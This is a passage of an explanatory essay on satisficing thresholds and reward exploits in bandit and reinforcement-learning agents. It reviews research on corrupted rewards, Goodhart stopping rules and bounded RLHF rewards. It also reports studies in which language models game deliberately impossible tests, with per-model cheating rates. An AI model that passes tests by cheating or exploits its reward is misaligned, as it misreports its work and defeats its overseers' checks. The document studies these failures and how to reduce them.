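| 5,760 (switch to UCB1) | 61 | 162 | 238 | 5,299 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 185 | 277 | 9,470 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 271 | 424 | 99,213 |

At the switch, Sat-UCB has used each procedure about as often as UCB1 would have. Before that, it is slower to favor D than UCB1, which sends D about 760 of the first thousand requests. In Michel and colleagues' twenty-arm experiment, with the threshold set at 1 and a best arm with a mean of 0.95, Sat-UCB likewise did a little worse than UCB1 at first and caught up in longer runs.

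They also prove that Sat-UCB's ordinary regret grows only with log T when the threshold is out of reach. At the help desk, each tenfold increase in the number of requests eventually adds at most about 40 units. The proof adds little to the standard one for UCB1. Sat-UCB can pull an inferior arm only if that arm's optimistic estimate is the highest or reaches the threshold. An unreachable threshold is at least as high as the best arm's mean, so in either case the inferior arm has to look about as good as the best one. The standard proof already limits how often that happens.

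This is a strength in bandit research, because one algorithm handles both cases, but it is a serious weakness for goal restraint. With a threshold of 0.60 and the rule of using whichever passing procedure the staff use most, Sat-UCB sent only one request to D. With a threshold of 1.05, that rule never applies, because no procedure passes. By setting the threshold too high, the company has replaced a restrained learner with a maximizing one, and the program gives no sign of the change.

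### A search that never settles

Other satisficing rules don't switch to a maximizing algorithm when the threshold is unreachable. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's rule scores each arm by multiplying its number of pulls by its average reward minus the threshold. If every average is below the threshold, every score is negative, and pulling an arm tends to lower its score further. The learner therefore keeps switching arms indefinitely.

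*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* examines this case. The learner drifts towards a balance in which arms that fall further short of the threshold get proportionally fewer pulls. At the help desk, a fixed threshold of 1.0 would give D about 86% of requests in the long run, with A, B and C sharing the rest. D's share would fall to 67% at a threshold of 1.05 and to 31% at a threshold of 2, which is close to choosing at random. Under this rule, raising an unreachable threshold further reduces optimization pressure, but it also sends more customers to A.

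The paper's simulations used eight arms that gave rewards of 0 or 1, with success rates drawn at random, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. With the threshold fixed at 1.0, ordinary regret grew linearly. A version that lowered the threshold in response to the evidence had much less regret and also outperformed Sat-UCB+.

The adjusted threshold is the best average so far plus a margin, but never more than the original threshold. The margin depends on how strongly the evidence rules out each other arm as the best. For an arm that the learner has pulled n times and whose average is d below the best, it is

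d × τ / (1 − τ), where τ = exp(−n × KL),

and the learner uses the largest of these margins. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between rewards with the two observed averages. After ten requests each to A, B and C, the help desk's threshold would drop from 1.0 to about 0.9815. The learner would then send D roughly 1,750 requests before it tried C again.

The adjustment therefore stops the endless exploration by sending nearly everything to D. The paper has no proof that its adjustment is optimal, and its tests cover only rewards of 0 and 1 whose averages stay the same over time. But the formula clearly moves the threshold towards the highest average the learner has found.

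### Reporting that nothing is good enough

A learner could also stop and report that no policy meets the threshold. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies a learner that must either name a policy whose expected reward meets the threshold or answer "None". Its answer must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. One of the paper's examples is the search for a new treatment that matches the known results of standard care. If no treatment does, doctors need to know that, and knowing which one came closest is of little use to them.

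Their algorithm may return "None" when even its optimistic estimate of the best policy's value is below the threshold, provided that estimate is strict enough for the required confidence. Nearly the same evidence makes Sat-UCB switch to UCB1 and try to maximize reward rather than stop. When the algorithm finds a promising policy, it tests that policy on fresh trials before recommending it.

Showing that no option meets the threshold can take a long time if one comes close. Suppose the company has removed D and set a threshold of 0.80, which leaves C as the best procedure, 0.08 short. Under the noise assumption used for the 13-unit ceiling, a single test at 95% confidence needs about 940 requests to rule out C. If the threshold were 0.73, the test would need about 60,000. Li and Cheung cite a proof that when the best option exactly equals the threshold, any learner with this kind of guarantee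 has an infinite expected search time.

Reporting failure also has limited safety benefits. If the exploit, D, is available and the threshold is 0.80, the correct answer is D. The learner answers "None" only if D falls short too, and it has to test D to find out. With a threshold of 1.05, a version of Sat-UCB that stopped at its switching point would have sent D about 5,300 requests before stopping.

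Limiting the number of draws, as in the earlier version of the first-acceptable rule, requires less sampling because the learner can give up without proving anything. Li and Cheung's algorithm has a similar stopping point. Each round of exploration has a budget, and if it runs out, the round returns "Not Completed" and the next round gets a larger budget. A designer who wanted restraint could hand the problem to a person at that point instead.

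### How sure is sure enough

Even if a good arm exists, the learner never knows its true mean. Reverdy and colleagues therefore add a second threshold, for confidence. An arm is acceptable if the learner believes, with probability greater than 1 − δ, that the arm's mean meets the satisfaction threshold. If δ is 0, the learner never stops exploring, because it requires certainty and no finite number of trials can provide it. If δ is above 0, the learner settles on a set of acceptable arms after a finite time. Reverdy and colleagues assume throughout that the satisfaction threshold is reachable.

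The two thresholds together favor D. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, the learner starts with no information about the procedures, and each procedure's observed average equals its true mean. To be 95% confident that a procedure meets a threshold of 0.60, the learner needs about 1,080 requests for B, 190 for C and 19 for D. At 99.9% confidence, the figures are about 3,820, 660 and 66. Requiring more confidence lengthens the search, but D still qualifies first.

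Michel and colleagues point out that a learner that explores and then commits permanently to one arm always has some chance of having chosen a bad one, so its expected shortfall grows with the length of the run. If there is a 5% chance that it has settled on A, it loses 0.01 units per request on average, and after 1,300 requests its average loss exceeds the 13-unit ceiling. Reverdy and colleagues' measure leaves this loss out because it counts no regret once the learner is confident enough.

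Sat-UCB avoids the problem without requiring certainty, because it keeps testing the arm it uses. At the help desk, doing the job also checks how well it is being done.

For other agents, checking is a separate activity that could consume many resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper about the motives of advanced AI, Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to verify repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each test is worth less than the last, but if the agent maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

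Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that it has miscounted, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first recount raises its probability of success by 4.5 percentage points, the second by 0.45, and the third by 0.045. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero. An agent satisfied with 99.9% confidence can stop after two recounts, because the chance of a miscount is then 0.05%.

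A confidence threshold overcomes Bostrom's argument in this simple case if reaching it ends the task. If the threshold only makes further recounts worthless, the agent has no reason to continue, but also no reason to stop. A small penalty for each recount would give it a reason to stop. With a penalty of just 0.001 percentage points per recount, even the maximizer would stop after four. Bostrom assumes that there is no relevant penalty of this kind.

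The threshold also has to be reachable. If there is a 1% chance that the agent's camera is faulty in a way that no recount can reveal, the agent's confidence can never exceed 99%. An agent that demands 99.9% then again has a reason to build better cameras, and then instruments to check those cameras. Here too, it needs a way to report failure.

Limiting how certain an agent must be also does not limit the resources it uses to become certain. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, one reader proposes letting a paperclip-making agent stop at 89% to 95% certainty. The reader would also restrict its energy, its computing and the area it may touch, and notes that Bostrom still expected such an agent to be extremely difficult to constrain. Unlike the confidence threshold, which affects only the agent's reason for continuing, these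 other restrictions directly address its effect on the world.

### A threshold that rises with success

People often raise their standards when things go well. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) shows that a satisficer who does this in a certain way ends up choosing the best option almost all the time.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker judges each option only by its own past results. It uses the same score as Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's rule, in which an untried option scores zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the threshold an aspiration level, but unlike a SatisfIA aspiration, it carries no penalty for overshooting.

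They require the threshold to be "realistic" and "ambitious". A realistic threshold moves part of the way towards the best average so far:

new threshold = α × old threshold + (1 − α) × best average so far,

where α is between 0 and 1. An ambitious threshold either starts very high or gets an occasional push to a fixed amount above the best average.

Realism alone can leave the learner with a mediocre option forever. In the noise-free help desk with α = 0.5 and a first threshold of 0.60, the learner tries A, which scores 0.40, and the threshold drops to 0.50. A is still unsatisfactory, so the learner tries B, which scores 0.65. The threshold then rises towards 0.65 but never passes it, so B remains satisfactory and the learner never tries C or D.

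Suppose a single push raises the threshold to 0.75, which is 0.10 above the best average. B, an honest procedure, is now unsatisfactory, so the learner might try C. C's 0.72 is also too low, because the threshold has fallen only to 0.735, so on the second request after the push the learner tries D, the exploit. D's 0.98 is satisfactory, and the threshold starts rising towards it.

A threshold that starts far too high and never comes down causes the opposite failure. Every option looks almost equally bad, so the decision maker uses them all about equally often. The same near-random behavior would appear at the help desk if its target were fixed and unreachable.

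Gilboa and Schmeidler prove two results for the case where both properties hold. First, for any probability below 1, a high enough starting threshold makes the share of choices that go to the best options approach 100% with at least that probability. How high depends on the options, so no single starting threshold works for every problem. Second, with repeated pushes, the share approaches 100% with probability 1 from any starting threshold. They conclude that it is "more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations", meaning that the repeated pushes matter more than a high starting threshold.

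The conditions are fairly strict. There must be finitely many options, and the same problem must recur, with independent rewards that have a fixed distribution and finite variance. The pushes must continue forever but become so rare that their share of all trials falls to zero. For the first result, the decision maker must also judge old rewards by the current threshold. Otherwise the best option might build up such a bad record against the high early threshold that the decision maker never returns to it.

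With infinitely many options and a high threshold, the decision maker may keep trying new ones forever. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought that similarity between options might help, since a shop that has tried a price of $20 has some idea of what would happen at $20.01. Guerdjikova (2008) shows that the comparable optimality result they expected does not hold in general. For one class of similarity functions, the decision maker ends up choosing only "corner" options, those at the edges of the available range. Changing the similarity function and how the threshold adapts can restore the result. The failure is hardly reassuring for safety, because a learner that chooses the highest or lowest price instead of the best one is not showing restraint.

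Ortner plans algorithms that would adjust the threshold between rounds of satisficing. He doesn't expect them to improve theoretical performance overall, because the regret of learning an optimal policy must still grow with the length of the run. He hopes instead for new insight into the boundary between satisficing and optimization, and for algorithms that work better in practice.

Suppose the help desk raised its threshold in steps and kept the rule of using whichever passing procedure the staff use most:

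| Threshold | Procedures that pass | Procedure used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | B, C, D | B |
| 0.70 | C, D | C |
| 0.80 | D | D |
| 1.05 | None | Mostly D, after the switch to UCB1 |

The first increase helps customers if C really is better than B. After the next increase, the staff's habits no longer affect the outcome, because only the exploit meets the threshold.

### What the threshold follows

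Whether a threshold rises or falls matters less than what it follows. Gilboa and Schmeidler's threshold can approach the best average from below, and the one in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* falls toward that average from above. Both lead the learner to D because both follow the highest measured reward. Allowing some slack does not necessarily help. If the help desk accepted anything within 10% of the best average so far, the threshold would be 0.882 after one trial of D, and C would not meet it.

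A threshold set by something other than the learner's results, such as the share of problems customers need solved, can keep the learner from maximizing. For this to work, the company has to keep the threshold fixed when scores improve, and the learner needs an alternative to maximizing when no option meets the threshold. But a fixed threshold only allows restraint and doesn't guarantee it, since Simple-Sat still goes to D when the threshold is 0.60.

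## Whether a threshold stops reward exploits

Unlike Simple-Sat, the first-acceptable rule does not compare scores, so it settles on a reward exploit only if it draws one before it draws an honest option that passes. Let h be the chance that a single draw is an honest option that meets the threshold, and let e be the chance that it is an exploit that does. The rule keeps each passing option in proportion to how often the learner draws it, so the chance that it settles on an exploit is

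e / (e + h).

If h is 0.20 and e is 0.01, the chance of settling on an exploit is about 5%. Suppose the task then becomes harder, or the designer raises the threshold, and h drops to 0.005. The exploit may be as easy as before, since disabling a reply form takes the same effort however hard the customers' questions are. If e stays at 0.01, the chance rises to about 67%, although the learner follows the same rule.

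The search also gets longer, from about 5 draws on average to about 67, which could serve as a warning. With a limit of 20 draws, the learner in the harder case would find an exploit 17% of the time, an honest option 9% of the time, and nothing acceptable the other 74% of the time.

With enough trials, a maximizer picks whichever option scores highest, whether that is an exploit or an honest option. A threshold can therefore lower the risk or raise it. Take two sets of a thousand equally likely options:

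| Exploits in the set | Exploits that pass | Honest options that pass | First-acceptable rule picks an exploit | Maximizer picks an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, with the highest score | 1 | 200 | 0.5% of the time | Always |
| Common, scoring just above the threshold | 100 | 10, some with higher scores | 91% of the time | Never |

Safety researchers who propose limits on optimization usually have rare exploits with extreme scores in mind. But a threshold does not protect against an exploit that is the easiest way to meet it.

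### Exploits with extremely high scores

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is an early analysis of rare exploits. In its model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. The two differ in a few corrupt states. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

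If any state could be corrupt in any way, no agent could do well. The robot could not tell, for example, if the reward for baking cakes was false and the reward for standing in the shower was genuine. Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the number of corrupt states. They also assume that high true rewards are common, with at least half of the states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on.

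Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost everything, because the state with the highest score may be corrupt. Their "quantilising" agent instead visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least S, picks one of them at random and stays there. If x is the share of exploits on its list, its long-run loss per step is at most

1 − S × (1 − x).

The share x is e/(e + h) for a learner that is equally likely to draw any state. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound works out as follows:

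| Threshold S | States on the list, per thousand | Share of exploits, at most | Loss per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | At least 200 | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.968 | At least 32 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | At least 10 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 0.998 | At least 2 | 50% | 0.50 |

A low threshold gives up honest reward, but a very high one leaves few honest states on the list. A threshold of about 0.968 gives the best guarantee.

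Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four accurate tiles showed their true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that seeks the highest reward, got stuck on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of at most 0.03. The quantilising agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77 with four accurate tiles, depending on its threshold, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with two. These results are close to the 0.72 and 0.60 predicted from the share of exploits. With one accurate tile, the agent earned only 0.05 to 0.38, below the predicted 0.45.

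The guarantee requires that the agent can reach every state and stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues say this is rarely true outside bandits and toy problems, so the result fits a bandit learner unusually well. But the guarantee covers only the long run and doesn't account for harm the agent does while visiting every state.

How often a random choice leads to an exploit also depends on whether the agent is choosing among actions or among states. In another of their examples, one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. With a hundred actions, a random action leads to the exploit 99% of the time, while a random choice between the two states does so half the time. An exploit can therefore be rare among the possible outcomes and still be what an agent usually reaches by picking actions at random.

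More recent work measures how far an agent departs from familiar behavior instead of counting corrupt states. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy, such as the habits of existing staff, and assume a known correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under that policy. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all true rewards that fit this correlation.

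Suppose the correlation at the help desk is 0.9 under the staff's habits. By Liu and colleagues' formula, always using C would improve on the staff's true results by at least 0.45 standard deviations, but always using D could be 11 standard deviations worse. The staff use D for only one request in a thousand, so even a high correlation is almost no evidence of how well D works. In tests on five environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also kept the agent close to a reference policy.

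### Stopping before the proxy fails

A designer can also limit optimization pressure by stopping the optimization early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a safe point to stop. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and gave each a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies. As they increased the optimization pressure on the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

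Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. These points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Optimization first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

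The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimization stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. This cutoff is half the fastest possible rate when θ is 30 degrees, and about 17% of it when θ is 10 degrees. Unlike a satisfaction threshold, the rule depends on how fast the score is rising, not how high it is.

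In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule.

The method is therefore only as good as the designer's estimate of θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing that estimate on the data used to learn the reward, or on expert judgments of the true reward. But Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because neither the error in the stated objective nor the gap between that objective and the trained system's behavior has a known mathematical form. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimization as a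 matter of principle. They offer no experiments, and the same unknowns make it hard to say where the limit should be.

### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. If this second stage goes on too long, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

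In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ways to limit the reward for high scores. One method was a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, for example, any higher score counted as 5. Lower ceilings led to better answers. This method resembles satisficing regret, which also treats everything above a set level alike.

Their preferred method subtracts a reference answer's score from each answer's score and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An answer that ties with the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, 4 points gives 0.98, and 8 points gives 0.9997. A higher score always increases the reward, but the increase is tiny once an answer is well ahead of the reference.

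They compared several methods on a small model, Gemma2-2B, using a common training algorithm called PPO. After one pass through the training data, another language model judged how often the new answers were better than those of the starting model, with a correction for length. On this measure the starting model scores 50%:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score, without bounds | 0.1% |
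| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping did not help, even though it always limits the reward. Its limits follow the average score, so they rise as the model learns to score higher, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's threshold follows the best average. The method that rescales between the lowest and highest scores so far also has moving limits, but it did nearly as well as the sigmoid.

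Fixed limits can fail too. Fu and colleagues also tried a steep sigmoid shifted to the right, the most like a pass mark of the curves they tested. It gives a reward of about 0.05 at 2 points and 0.95 at 4. The model learned slowly at first, and later in training its answers got worse while its score stayed high. When the reward is nearly flat above the pass mark, the model has little incentive to seek extreme scores, but a good answer and an exploit also get almost the same reward.

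The gentler sigmoid lengthened the period in which both the score and the quality of the answers were high, so the exact timing of early stopping mattered less. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off. This is easier than estimating θ but has no comparable guarantee.

Part of the improvement probably comes from steadier training. PPO uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Bounding the reward helped less with GRPO, which does not use a critic. The experiments support bounded rewards as a training method, but weakening the incentive to exploit the reward model may explain only part of the benefit.

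### A capped reward with a shortcut

A cap removes the reward for overshooting, but an agent may still find a quick way to reach the cap. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in small grid worlds. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, and finishing sooner earns more.

The agent also receives a second reward, loosely modeled on hunger. The agent has three "needs": to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the matching activity reduces it. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. On each step, the second reward equals the decrease in drive, so it is negative when the drive rises.

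Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The drive cannot fall below zero, so the agent can collect at most 0.75 from its needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero, and trained them with PPO. Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it, using the same random seeds. In a second task, which involved finding a key and a ball, the number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

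The agents could have earned more by completing the task than by only using the shortcut, so a higher reward does not explain why they used it. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total, with or without the shortcut. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found a route to the goal that earned more in every one. With the shortcut available, an agent following the best route would press the reset once or twice, then complete the task, and earn at least 1.46. The trained agents typically earned only about 0.7 on the DoorKey layouts.

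So the agents failed to learn what the reward favored. A perfect maximizer would choose D at the help desk, but in DoorKey it would reach the goal. Analyzing which policy earns the most would therefore have predicted success in DoorKey. Showing that an exploit earns less than the intended behavior is not enough to rule it out, because the learner may not discover this.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent choosing among the seven actions at random resets its needs about once every seven steps, which keeps them low and already earns most of the 0.75. The needs then do little to guide it towards keys and doors, and it reaches the goal too rarely to learn from the experience. The trained agents did act almost at random. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

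Under one training setting, the capped reward was worse than no extra reward at all. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20, but adding the shortcut as well lowered it to 1 of 20. Metoyer then charged the agent for each reset:

| Cost per reset | Runs solved, out of 20 | Median episode length late in training |
|---|---|---|
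| 0 | 1 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 22 steps |

With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, the agents used the reset about 27 times per episode and lost about 0.27, well below the 0.75 available from their needs. With a penalty of 0.1, the same number of resets would have lost them 2.7. At that penalty, the agents solved the task in every run, although Metoyer had predicted that they would keep using the shortcut and succeed in only 3 of 20.

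The remedy is easy to apply, but the designer must know which action is the shortcut. The experiments also cover only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer calculated the best routes after the experiments and assumed an agent that can see the whole layout, but the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them.

### Tests that only have to be passed

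Many programming tasks for language models count as done when the program passes a set of tests, and a program earns nothing extra for exceeding that threshold. If exploits came only from pursuing extreme scores, they should be rare in these tasks.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, so an honest model should fail every task. In the opening calculation's terms, h is zero and every pass is an exploit.

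GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on realistic software repairs and 54% in another. It passed only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems. The more capable models tested generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

These rates show that a modest goal does not stop models from cheating when cheating is the only way to reach it. They do not estimate how often models cheat on ordinary work, where honest solutions usually exist. The models were also not being trained during the test, so the results do not show which rewards produced the behavior.

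*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, using twenty small programming tasks. Each model made 120 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model's reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification, so few of these cases were misunderstandings.

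Cheating also varies widely between models on tasks that are not deliberately impossible. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI safety tests. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. The scenarios were the same for every model, so e and h depend on what a particular model tends to try as well as on the task.

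Repeated failure makes cheating more likely. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models resubmit their work after failing raised the average success rate on ordinary software repairs from 80% to 83%, and raised the cheating rate on impossible versions of the tasks from 33% to 38%. In an exploratory comparison by Ozer and Nti, telling three models that they had failed repeatedly raised their cheating rate from 68% to 86%. A satisficing learner that keeps searching until something passes faces a similar problem, because each failed honest attempt gives it another chance to find an exploit.

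Giving the model an honest way to finish can help more than changing the threshold. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a person, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero for the models tested, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks.

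Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in any of 280 attempts, not even Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had always cheated before. Under the original instructions, the task would be accepted once all the tests passed, so some of the earlier cheating may have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more.

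A bandit learner cannot receive such an instruction, because it sees only its rewards. Everitt and colleagues identified the same limitation in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so a corrupt state gives corrupt evidence about its own reward. They prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also check each state from a state known to be reliable, or from enough different states that the reliable ones outnumber the corrupt ones. With at most one corrupt source, three independent reports are enough. The help desk could get one such report by phoning some of the customers whose requests D had closed.

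## Whether bandit results hold for agents that act over time

The bandit guarantees so far all rely on the assumption that pulling an arm yields a reward and some information but changes nothing else. For example, when the help desk closes a request with procedure D, the same four procedures are available for the next customer, with the same average scores.

### What a bandit leaves out

Michel (2024), in *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts bandits with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of reinforcement learning. In an MDP, an action earns a reward and can also change the state of the environment, which affects the results of later choices. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the average reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action.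 A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state.

Suppose the help-desk agent can disable the reply form for the whole website. Doing so uses up one request, which scores 0. Every later request then scores 0.98 until the agent uses up another request to restore the form. Although disabling the form has the lowest immediate reward, it is the best action over a long run because it raises the average from C's 0.72 to 0.98. A learner that compared actions by their immediate rewards would avoid this exploit, but an agent that plans ahead would find it.

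The agent in this example can still undo what it did. In a standard bandit, a bad pull loses one trial's reward, and the learner can choose a better arm next time. But an agent that erases the customer database may never have a good option again, so an occasional mistake can matter more than the average quality of all its other choices.

A standard bandit also has no arm that gives the learner resources it can use later, such as money, computing power or new permissions. In the wider world, these resources make almost any target easier to reach, even a modest one, so an agent with a harmless goal may still have a reason to acquire them.

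Finally, choosing an arm in a bandit problem cannot change the algorithm that makes the choice, but a capable agent might be able to edit its own program or build another agent. A "good enough" threshold in its code would then limit its behavior only while the agent keeps the threshold and does the work itself.

### A fixed ceiling with many states

Michel proved a guarantee only for deterministic MDPs, where each action's result is certain. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) extends the fixed upper bound on satisficing regret to MDPs with random outcomes. Policies take the place of arms, and a policy is good enough if its long-run average reward per step is at least the threshold S. Each step under a worse policy increases the regret by the difference between S and that policy's average reward.

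Their main algorithm, SAT-RL, begins by trying every action in every state several times, and uses the results to estimate a model of the environment. It then repeats the following steps:

- It computes the best policy for the estimated model.
- If that policy's estimated average reaches S, the agent follows it until it has visited every state that the policy keeps returning to.
- If the estimated average is below S, the agent collects more samples of every action in every state.

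When the best policy exceeds the threshold by a margin h, the expected satisficing regret stays below a ceiling that does not depend on the length of the run. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that is usually negligible, the ceiling is proportional to

k n² d^(7/2) / h² + G k n² w³ / g².

Here k is the number of actions, n is the number of states, and g and G are the smallest and largest gaps among the policies that fall short of the threshold. The other two quantities, d and w, have no counterpart in a bandit. The diameter, d, is the average time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The worst-case diameter, w, is defined the same way, but for the slowest policy that gets there at all.

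So the ceiling depends heavily on how quickly the agent can recover from a bad state. If recovery takes ten times as long, the first term becomes about 3,200 times as large. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner suspect that parts of the formula, including the third power of w, come from their method of proof, but they expect the diameter to appear in any correct formula.

The theorem assumes that the diameter is finite, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and can always recover from a mistake. If the help-desk agent could disable the form but never restore it, SAT-RL would fail at the first stage. With two states, it has to try each action at least three times in each state, but after disabling the form once, it could never return to the earlier state to disable it again. The theorem therefore extends the bandit result to actions with lasting but reversible effects, not to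 actions with permanent effects.

### The agent still carries out the best plan it knows

The threshold has little influence on what SAT-RL does after it stops exploring. Ortner writes that the planning parts of the algorithms "simply use optimization".

In the noiseless version of the help desk where the form can be restored, the agent first tries everything, including disabling the form. Under its estimated model, leaving the form disabled would score 0.98 on average. Always using C would score 0.72, which also meets the threshold of 0.60, but SAT-RL never considers settling for that. It disables the form and leaves it disabled. Simple-Sat chose D in the bandit version for much the same reason.

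The agent may still end up with less than the maximum. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner note that if several policies meet the threshold, their algorithms may stay with an inferior one, and ordinary regret then grows in proportion to the length of the run. This happens when the agent's estimates wrongly rank that policy first, and a safety case can't rely on such errors.

A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, covers the case where no policy meets the threshold. It explores with UCRL2, a standard method for learning the best policy, so it becomes a maximizer much as Sat-UCB does.

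Sat-UCB's guarantee allowed a free choice among the arms that passed, and a safety designer could use that freedom. SAT-RL might allow something similar, because the main steps of its proof require a policy whose estimated average reaches S and make little use of the fact that the policy is the best one. But Hajiabolhassan and Ortner don't prove a guarantee for other ways of choosing a policy. Ortner wants to study planners that stop at a good-enough policy, and expects their regret guarantees to be weaker. The reason is computing time, as it was for Simon in chess, since these planners could find a policy much faster in large problems.

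### Hitting a target over several steps

SatisfIA's agents plan with a different objective, because overshooting an aspiration counts as missing it. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports Dumas's experiments with agents that had to learn this behavior by trial and error. Q-learning estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each state. An ordinary Q-learner then picks the action with the highest estimate.

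The first version of Dumas's agent has a setting between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent aims for a point that fraction of the way up the range from its worst action to its best. At 0 it minimizes reward and at 1 it maximizes it. In a bandit, the average reward rises linearly with the setting. At the help desk, a setting of 0.5 would give an average reward of 0.69, halfway between A's 0.40 and D's 0.98.

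This fails when one choice leads to another. Suppose an agent can stop with nothing or continue, and if it continues it can take a reward of either 0 or 1. With a setting of 0.5, the second choice is worth 0.5 on average. The first choice is then between 0 and 0.5, and halfway between them is 0.25, so the expected reward is the square of the setting. With ten such choices in a row, it would be the tenth power, so a setting of 0.9 would yield about 0.35.

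In Dumas's experiments, the relationship between the setting and the reward the agent collected was linear in a repeated bandit task and looked roughly quadratic in a gridworld where the agent steers a boat. A second gridworld gave a similar but noisier curve. A designer therefore can't predict from the setting how much reward the agent will collect. Any setting below 1 rules out full maximization, but Dumas notes that the agent may still come close enough to try to exploit the reward.

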